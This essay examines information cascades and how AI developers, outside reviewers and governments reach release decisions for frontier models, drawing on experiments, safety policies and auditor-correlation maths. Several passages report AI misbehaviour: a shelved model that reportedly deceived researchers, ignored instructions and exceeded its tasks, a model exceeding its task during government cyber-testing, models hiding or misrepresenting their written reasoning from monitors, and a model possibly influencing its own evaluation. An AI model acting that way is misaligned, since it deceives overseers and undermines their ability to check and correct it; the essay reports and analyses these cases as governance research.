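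The problem remains when results vary from person to person. In another of Cao and Hirshleifer's examples, one project succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%, but nobody knows these rates. A misleading signal leads the first person to try the 70% project, and she succeeds. Later people have no reason to switch while that project's successes outnumber its failures. In this example, there is a 57% chance that the successes will always outnumber the failures.

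Published results can also start a cascade sooner. Suppose the first person chooses a familiar option, and the second has a signal that barely persuades her to try the new one. If she hears that the familiar option did slightly better than expected, she may choose that instead, and nobody else learns what her signal was. Cao and Hirshleifer show that delaying the news can improve later decisions here. *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011), the published version of their paper, also concludes that communication can reduce average accuracy.

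### Asking the person before

People can also ask their predecessors what they knew. Cao and Hirshleifer first suppose that each person sees all earlier choices, learns the signal of the person just before her, and follows her own signal when in doubt. If Ann and Bob both approve, Carol approves whatever her signal is. Dan then learns Carol's signal, and if hers and his are both unfavourable, he rejects and ends the cascade.

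If Dan approves, however, the cascade becomes permanent. Suppose the fifth person, Eve, has an unfavourable signal and learns that Dan had one too. She can work out that Carol's was favourable, because otherwise Dan would have rejected. That makes three favourable signals against two, so Eve approves, and so does everyone after her.

No information would be lost if each person passed on everything she had learned and asking her took no time, effort or money. Cao and Hirshleifer prove that if asking takes any of these, however little, people eventually stop asking. In their simplest example, nobody ever asks. Ann's and Bob's choices already reveal their signals, and Carol's and Dan's signals together could at most cancel those out. Dan therefore gains nothing by asking Carol, although people who choose later would benefit if he did.

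Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018), in *Social Learning with Questions*, proved that when asking takes no effort, one well-chosen yes-or-no question to the previous person lets people far enough down the line become almost certain of the truth. During a cascade of approvals, the questions track whether a run of favourable signals has occurred. For example, the chance that three people in a row all have favourable signals is 30% if the proposal is good and 4% if it is bad. Learning that this did not happen lowers the odds that the proposal is good by about a quarter. After enough such answers, somebody has reason to reject it.

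This result holds only if people answer truthfully and everyone knows which questions the others ask. Many people must also ask questions that are no use to them, just to pass the answers on. An organisation could make this part of the job, for instance by requiring each reviewer to record on a handover form whether her own evidence supported her decision.

### Reviews that only buyers write

Online reviews combine published decisions with published results. Le, Subramanian and Berry (2016), in *Quantifying the utility of imperfect reviews in stopping information cascades*, studied reviews that are sometimes wrong. According to Smirnov and Starkov's summary of this and related work in *Designing Social Learning* (2025), imperfect communication can make cascades more likely, while perfect communication could reduce the losses.

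One reason is that only buyers write reviews. Poor reviews eventually stop people from wrongly buying a bad product, but when people wrongly avoid a good one, no new reviews appear. Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016), in *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, tested this with undergraduates at Ohio State University. A jar was equally likely to be good or bad, and each student privately saw a ball that indicated which it was with 5/9 accuracy. Students then chose in turn whether to buy. Buying earned 20 points if the jar was good and lost 20 if it was bad, plus or minus a random amount of up to 30. Passing earned nothing. In one version, each purchase automatically produced a truthful rating of whether the buyer had gained points, which matched the jar's quality 4/7 of the time.

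Suppose the first student buys and leaves a bad rating, and the second passes. Their choices alone would cancel out, but the rating lowers the odds that the jar is good to 3 to 4. Even a favourable signal would raise them only to 15 to 16, so the third student and everyone after her should pass.

The students bought far more often than they should have. Without ratings, cascades of buying and passing should have been equally common, but buying cascades were nearly four times as common. With ratings, they were 2.5 times as common. Ratings also broke cascades, making them shorter and more numerous. Conlon and colleagues found some signs of the predicted harm to good products, but these were much smaller than the effect of the students' eagerness to buy. Earlier experiments had not found this bias, perhaps because they offered two risky options rather than one risky and one safe.

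### When nobody sees a decision not to act

A company can see which rivals have adopted a new technology, but it rarely knows how many considered and rejected it. Two adoptions are strong evidence for the technology if only two companies considered it, but weak evidence if twenty did.

In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested how people cope with this in an experiment with 195 participants at University College London. Participants decided in turn whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and knew how many people had already invested. They didn't know their place in line, so they couldn't tell how many had declined. Before each round, participants chose what they would do for every possible signal and number of investments. They earned £7 for each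 correct decision in three randomly chosen rounds.

In theory, a person who sees no investments should still follow her own signal. If everyone who saw no investments declined, nobody would ever invest, and she would learn nothing from seeing no investments. Once enough people have invested, she should invest regardless of her signal.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
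| Saw no investments, had a favourable signal and invested | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Investments needed to outweigh an unfavourable signal | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Saw at least that many, had an unfavourable signal and invested | 86% | 66% | 55% |

In the larger groups, more than half of participants with favourable signals declined to invest when they saw no investments. People in most cascade experiments give their own signals too much weight, but these participants read too much into the absence of investments. They invested no more than 40% of the time, although the theory predicts almost 60%.

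This mistake does little harm to the person who makes it if others behave as the theory predicts. With a favourable signal and no visible investments, the odds that the project is good are about 1.5 to 1 in a group of three, but only 1.03 to 1 in a group of ten and almost even in a group of nineteen. The mistake mainly harms later people, who never learn about the favourable signals. Publishing the number of people who considered an option and declined it would make the inference much easier. Publishing their reasons would help even more, since some may have declined because of price and others because of a safety problem.

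### Publishing evidence without names

A meeting record contains both evidence and the names of the people who offered it. Publishing the names can lead members to prepare more carefully, but also to conform.

Both effects appeared at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Until 1993, most members did not know that staff kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. That year the committee agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay, so researchers can compare discussions that members thought were private with later ones they knew would become public.

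Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with chairman Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposals. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat published a study that used software to identify the topics members discussed. They compared newer members with experienced ones, because newer members have more reason to worry about their reputations. After the change, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when discussing the state of the economy, which suggests they prepared better. But they took less part in the debate about what to do, where they also covered fewer topics and spoke more like Greenspan.

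Hansen and colleagues also measured how much each member influenced what others later said. On this measure, the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity. In 1994 the committee began announcing its interest-rate decisions immediately, which could explain part of any change over time. Comparing newer and experienced members reduces this problem but misses any effect that was the same for both.

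Otto Swank and Bauke Visser proposed in 2007 that committees have a reason to hide disagreement. In their model, able members always receive correct evidence and the others receive random evidence, so disagreement proves that at least one member is not able. If two members each have a 2/3 chance of being able, agreement raises each member's chance to 77% and disagreement lowers it to 40%. The model therefore predicts that members who care about their reputations will appear to agree in public, and will sometimes approve a risky project after disagreeing in private, because approval suggests that they agreed.

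In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) tested this with 282 participants in Rotterdam. Pairs received private signals, discussed them in a private chat and decided whether to approve a project that would gain 110 points or lose 120. In some versions, each member then stated how confident she was in the decision. Four evaluators saw the decision and any statements, but not the signals, and estimated the chance that each member was able. In some versions, higher estimates increased the members' pay.

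When members' pay depended on the evaluators, 71% of their statements were "very confident", compared with 28% when it did not. Yet members misreported their signals to each other less than 1% of the time. The evaluators partly allowed for the exaggeration by giving less credit for a "very confident" statement when members had a reason to make one. The prediction about decisions failed, because pairs with conflicting signals approved the project about as often whether or not their reputations were at stake.

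The exaggerated statements were still useful. By Renes and Visser's measure, decisions and statements together contained about ten times as much information about members' ability as decisions did in the version without statements. But published statements of confidence are a poor substitute for the signals themselves, which members had shared honestly in private.

Renes and Visser also cite an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018), in which making the discussion public led to worse decisions. Members shared less and became unwilling to change their minds. A committee can avoid some of this by publishing its test results and arguments without saying who raised them. But readers then cannot give more weight to the better-informed members, and in a small committee they may still guess who said what.

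In an experiment, Çelen, Kariv and Schotter compared the effect of seeing an earlier participant's advice with that of seeing the participant's choice. The two were equally informative in theory, but people responded more strongly to the advice. If this holds elsewhere, a recommendation published without its evidence may start a cascade more easily than a bare decision would.

### What publication can cost

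An organisation that publishes only some of its evidence can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose a company runs three tests, each right 2/3 of the time, and publishes only the one favourable result. A reader who thinks it ran one test doubles her odds that the product is safe, while a reader who knows about all three can infer that the other two were unfavourable and halve her odds. Clinical trial registers address this problem by having researchers record a trial before it begins, so others can notice if the results never appear.

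People sometimes report evidence selectively because they want to help others. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, people buy a product only if they expect to benefit, but afterwards they want their reviews to help others. An honest account of a mildly bad experience might put off the next buyer, and then nobody would learn more about the product. Reviewers therefore do best to describe very good and very bad experiences accurately and stay vague about those in between. Smirnov and Starkov suggest that the same reasoning could justify suppressing weak negative results in science if publishing them would discourage valuable research.

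This argument holds only if there is no better way to get people to experiment. An organisation that can pay for another test does not need to mislead anyone into trying the product. The case for vagueness is also weaker when the product might injure the next person who tries it.

Other evidence is risky to publish because of who might use it. A description of how testers broke into a computer system can help attackers, and detailed test data can show rivals how a product works. Security researchers often tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero normally gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. When evidence has to stay secret for longer, independent reviewers can examine it and publish how much it changed their odds that the product is safe. Others can then combine that figure with their own evidence. If the reviewers said only that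 they were satisfied, others could copy that decision but would not know how strong the evidence was.

Publication can also discourage people from gathering evidence. If Ann publishes a test result, Bob gains nothing from an equally reliable test. A result that agrees with hers would not change his choice, and one that disagrees would leave him with even odds. If testing takes any money or effort, he won't do it, and neither will anyone after him, so the whole group relies on one test that is right 67% of the time. In this example, the same would happen if Bob saw only Ann's decision, because it reveals her result. But publication also causes the problem in cases where her decision alone would have left him unsure of her result.

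Renes and Visser describe a related trade-off in an experiment by Fehrler and Moritz Janas (2021). Experts gathered more information when the decision-maker consulted them individually, but they combined it better as a group. An organisation can get some of both benefits by collecting every reviewer's test results separately before publishing any of them.

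## How are AI release decisions made now, and could cascades form?

A company deciding whether to release an AI model can see which models its rivals have released, but rarely all the test results behind those releases. Cascades can form in these conditions, depending on who judges each model, what they have already heard, and why they approve it.

### Inside the companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how that company judges catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The current version took effect in July 2026. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the models it has released and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The judgments come in this order:

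| Step | Who judges | What they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal experts, who draft the report | Test results and other evidence |
| 2 | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | The draft |
| 3 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide | The report and the feedback |
| 4 | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body | The decision, the report and the internal feedback |
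| 5 | Outside reviewers, if Anthropic has engaged any | A private version of the report |

The two executives decide last among the staff, and they read evidence and criticism instead of a list of votes. The board learns their decision before forming its own view, but it can check their reasoning. The policy doesn't specify whether people who give feedback see one another's comments before giving their own, or whether the two executives reach their views separately, so people could copy one another at either stage.

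Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. When it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may be using the model before outsiders read about it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management decides, The Decoder reported when the company revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities needs a safety case, which is a structured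 argument that the risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body must accept this argument before general release.

Some of these judgments rest more on opinion than on measurement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to the model's system card, which describes its tests, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

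The result of such a survey can depend on whom the company questions again. Suppose 5 of 20 employees say that a model has crossed a threshold, 15 say that it has not, and one in five answers of each kind is a misunderstanding. If the company asks all 20 to clarify, one "yes" becomes a "no" and three "no" answers become "yes", which brings the number of "yes" answers to seven. If it asks only the five who gave the alarming answer, the number falls to four, which is further from the accurate count of seven than the original five, even though every correction was genuine.

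### What outside reviewers see

In October 2026, three staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section, from Anthropic's August report, concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they read Anthropic's conclusion along with its evidence and had no separate evidence of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none altered their conclusions.

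A veto over publishing reviews can matter even if a company never uses it, because readers who see no review cannot tell whether the company suppressed an unfavourable one or never asked for any. A favourable review is still good evidence if the reviewers wrote what they thought.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR therefore did not simply copy Anthropic's judgment, although its review came out more than two months after the report.

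METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator or rival who reads the assessment therefore learns what METR concluded but has few means of checking it.

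Outsiders are gaining more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Under the July policy, however, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important evidence, so this requirement depends on the company's own judgment. The Trust can also request a review.

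The policy gives reviewers the report within a week of the board receiving it and asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the executives have already approved the report. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

### What governments see

Government testers can produce evidence that did not come from the company. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and published its findings in August 2026, so other developers and governments could use them too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models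 were off, so the result is better evidence of how the model behaves than of how safe a released product would be.

The US system is voluntary and more private. Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government, then signed a new order in June 2026 (CGTN, 2026). Under the testing framework that followed, companies may submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, under confidentiality terms, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. If the results stay confidential, a rival can see that the company released its model after the tests, but not whether the testers were worried.

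The White House also has voluntary commitments from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed an accord on AI in September. In December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated roadmap for technical controls |
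| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls should, among other things, ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines also gives each company a month to read its rivals' roadmaps before its own standards are due. The companies may learn from one another, or all settle on whatever the first roadmap proposed.

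### Rules that refer to other models

Some rules let a decision about one model depend on decisions about others. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

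This clause applies because the rival's system is dangerous, and it does not treat the rival's release as proof that such systems are safe. Its rationale is that holding back prevents less harm once people can get something similar elsewhere. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, but they would work less well if several companies had the same clause. Each company might add too little risk to count as meaningful, but together they could add a lot.

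Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Under the new policy, it gives two cases in which it would delay development and release as needed:

- If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
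- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither case applies if one competitor has a comparable model and weak protections. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain how the comparison with competitors affected the assessment.

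Companies may also imitate one another's policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI expected Anthropic's rewrite of its policy to influence other companies. It hoped that they would adopt Risk Reports but feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its use of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

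Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must normally bring in outside evaluators, but they can skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, and the company must not foresee any materially different danger. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code was published. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

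Comparing a new model with a reference model saves work when the two really are alike. But if the assessment of the reference model was wrong, the approvals of five later models that rely on it can repeat the mistake. An observer might count six approvals even though only one model was fully assessed.

Experience with earlier models can itself be useful evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this experience as one of four arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The other three draw on deliberately adversarial training experiments, how the company trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour.

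A trouble-free record is stronger evidence of safety if an unsafe model would probably have caused visible trouble. If an unsafe model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident within six months, six months without one would multiply the odds that the model was safe by about 1.4. If the chance was only 5% because the model was good at concealing its behaviour, the same six months would multiply the odds by about 1.05.

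### A shelved model and doubts among staff

OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had launched the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September.

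OpenAI was not in a cascade when it made that decision, because its own evidence outweighed both its recent release and those of its rivals. The case is weaker evidence about less obvious dangers, since a company might act on a blatant failure and still discount a mildly worrying test result. The public also seldom hears about models that companies hold back.

Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make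 it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The report shows that staff disagree, but not how many hold each view, since people who talk to a journalist are not a random sample. The companies had not released the models it discusses, so it is not an example of a company overriding its staff's doubts. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, which would be a serious failure but not a cascade.

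### Reporting a danger

Private doubts can correct a decision only if they reach someone who can act on them. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, an option the US nuclear regulator's dissent process does not offer. Anthropic's staff can choose among several recipients, and the board receives quarterly updates. The company also promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. This channel is for breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe even though everyone followed the procedure would have to raise the concern through the feedback on the Risk Report.

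California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

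The EU's AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants, whether they report inside the company or to the authorities.

These laws most help people who have evidence of a violation or a grave danger. A reviewer who only thinks her colleagues are too confident may not qualify, yet a cascade hides this kind of moderate evidence.

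### What would show a cascade

Suppose a reviewer's tests leave her with odds of 3 to 1 that a model is safe. An unsafe release would do four times as much harm as withholding a safe model, so she should approve only if the odds are better than 4 to 1. Then a rival releases a similar model. She takes that as evidence that her own model is safe, which raises her odds above 4 to 1, and she approves it.

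An outsider who sees her approve the release can't tell which of two reasons she had. She may have taken the rival's release as evidence of safety. If rivals release 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, the rival's release multiplies her odds by 1.5, from 3 to 1 up to 4.5 to 1. Or she may have learned nothing about safety but concluded that withholding her model would now prevent only half as much harm. She would then need odds of only 2 to 1, which she already had.

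Only the first case could be a cascade, and only if 3 to 1 was the most alarming result her tests could have produced. If a worse result could have left her with even odds, the rival's release would have raised those odds only to 1.5 to 1, and she would have refused. Others could then still learn something about her evidence from her approval.

The rival's release is also weaker evidence than an earlier vote in a committee, because the rival was judging a different model. If there is only an even chance that the two models share the same dangers, and otherwise their dangers are unrelated, her odds stay below 4 to 1 and she withholds her model. Cascades are therefore more likely when companies build similar models and worry about the same dangers.

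To identify a cascade, an investigator would need to know what the reviewer thought before she heard about other releases, and why she changed her mind. The main explanations for a run of similar approvals would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Judgments before seeing other releases | What a rival's release changes | Likely effect of new public evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Some point to "unsafe" | How safe the reviewer thinks her model is | Even moderate evidence may stop approvals |
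| Competition | Some may point to "unsafe" | The cost of holding back | Small, unless rivals hold back too |
| Shared tests | Mostly "safe", and possibly all wrong together | Little | Large if it shows that the tests were faulty |
| Agreement based on good, varied evidence | Mostly "safe" | Little | Small, unless the new evidence is strong |
| Fear of objecting | Some point to "unsafe", but people keep quiet | How hard it is to object | Private views change more than votes |

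The evidence is clearest for competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their documents that they may change which safeguards they require depending on what rivals do, and some of their employees worry about commercial pressure.

Companies that all rely on the same check also risk making the same mistake. Developers have long checked models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

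There is also some evidence of real agreement. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low after seeing extensive confidential data.

None of the decisions described here clearly involved a reviewer whose own evidence suggested a model was unsafe but who approved it because others had released theirs. This is only weak evidence that cascades are rare, because the published procedures give the order of the steps but not what each person believed at each step. Anthropic's policy does not require the two executives to record their views before they read other people's feedback, and its published Risk Reports need not include individual opinions. Without such records, even someone inside the company might be unable to tell afterwards whether a rival's release had persuaded a reviewer that the model was safe, or whether the reviewer had decided that the disadvantages of waiting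 were too great.

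## Which remedies could AI developers and regulators use?

A company that wants to know how its reviewers reached a release decision could start by recording each one's view before discussion. Whether this or any other remedy would also improve the decision depends on five conditions:

- The judges hold different evidence.
- The organiser can keep them from seeing one another's views.
- Somebody can later check the outcome.
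- Disclosing the evidence is safe.
- There is enough time.

Changing who speaks first takes no extra time and does not require disclosure or checkable outcomes. It works only if members have different evidence and have not already heard each other's opinions. Reviewers who have tested the same model together for weeks have usually heard those opinions already.

The usefulness of collecting private judgments before discussion depends on the same two conditions. Sealed estimates add little if everyone has read the same report, and they come too late if reviewers have already read the company's conclusion. But collecting them takes hours rather than weeks and doesn't require waiting for an outcome.

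Rewarding people for accuracy, including for being right when the majority is wrong, requires checkable outcomes. A company often learns within weeks whether outsiders have bypassed a safeguard, but it may never learn whether a model made a catastrophe slightly more likely. Peer prediction doesn't need outcomes, but it gives weak incentives when problems are rare.

Protecting dissent requires enough time to answer it. A company that releases a model every month or two could meet the US nuclear regulator's new target of 11 to 15 business days for handling an objection to a draft, but could not accommodate the regulator's old figure of 59 days.

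Publishing evidence depends most on disclosing it safely, because details of how a safeguard was bypassed can help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving full audit reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. In its risk document on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. Readers can then learn whether reviewers who saw the full text thought the redactions were reasonable.

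| Remedy | Company panel | Regulator with outside auditors | Several companies or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change who speaks first | Small help: the chair knows who is expert, but members often know each other's views | Little use: auditors can report in writing and need not take turns | No: nobody controls the order of releases |
| Collect private judgments first | Yes: it is cheap, and the company controls who sees what | Yes: auditors can report before they read the company's conclusion | Partly: a joint body could collect sealed assessments, but everyone sees the releases |
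| Reward accuracy | Partly: the company can score forecasts of outcomes it can check | Partly: the regulator can pay for proven flaws, but should not tie pay to the verdict | Partly: rewards for finding flaws can be open to anyone, but there is no common paymaster |
| Protect dissent | Yes: the people with doubts are on the staff | Yes: auditors need the right to disagree in public | Partly: a company can hold back a model, but rivals may never hear why |
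| Publish evidence | Yes: staff can share most of it safely inside the company | Yes: the regulator sees everything and the public sees a redacted version | Most valuable here, but hardest: the readers include rivals and attackers |

Companies and countries have no chair to manage how they decide as a group, so a government that wants better decisions has to improve the evidence available to them. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who cannot give orders but can pay to make each person's private signal more accurate. Once people are confident, small improvements don't change their decisions, because the public belief still outweighs the better signals. The government must therefore pay for better tests before a consensus forms, or for a test strong enough to overturn it.

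### Why ten judges may be worth two

Of the five conditions, different evidence is the hardest to judge from outside, because it is a matter of degree. Suppose several auditors estimate the same risk and a chair averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance v, a measure of its typical size. The errors of any two auditors have correlation r, which is 0 if one error is no help in predicting the other and 1 if they always match. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of:

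v × (1 + (n−1)r) / n

With m independent auditors, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent auditors that n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Ten auditors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
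| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits, mainly for errors that follow a bell curve, and found them "remarkably low". For errors of that kind, the formula also shows how far a chair should move her odds. If each of ten reports would on its own double the odds that a model is safe, together they multiply the odds by 1,024 when their errors are independent, but by only about 3.5 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

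Only the correlation between auditors' errors matters here. Good auditors' estimates should rise and fall together from one model to the next, because the auditors are all measuring the same thing.

Suppose five auditing firms run the same published tests, and flaws in those tests account for half the variance of each firm's error. Together, the five firms provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Two firms with unrelated errors would provide more information than any number of firms that relied on those tests. So before a regulator pays for another audit, it should ask what the new auditor will do differently.

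*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of validating the company's, which should make their errors less alike. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Current practice falls short of these recommendations. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that about two-thirds were only concepts or proposals.

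The formula is for averages. If a single proven flaw is enough to stop a release, the chair needs to know how often all the auditors miss the same flaw, and she can't work this out from correlations between pairs. Suppose two companies each have three auditors. At company A, each flaw is equally likely to be missed by all three, only the first, only the second or only the third. At company B, each flaw is equally likely to be missed by nobody, the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. In both companies, each auditor misses half the flaws and each pair misses a quarter together, exactly as if their errors were independent. But at company A a quarter of flaws are missed by all three auditors, while at company B every flaw is caught by at least one.

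*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 language models from 21 developers all failed on the same maths problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models implied that this would happen on only 2.3%.

### AI models as reviewers

Companies already use AI models to help test AI models. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, but did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, objects that the AI evaluators for that later model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

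Combining judgments from several developers' models helps less than the number of models suggests, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth an estimated 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

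Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, even when those people were divided, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on another test, which had fixed right answers, the nine models were worth only 2.0. Simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4 and 5.8.

The overlap seems even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three models would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would provide as much as 2.1.

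*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same developer shared slightly more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

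Even when different models make less similar errors, the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) had 15 models judge whether simple claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and when the verdicts were read another way, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence as well as through a shared blind spot, so switching to a less similar reviewer may not help if it is also less accurate.

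Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. The organiser asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is below 72 and whether it is above 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The check cannot detect the shared mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

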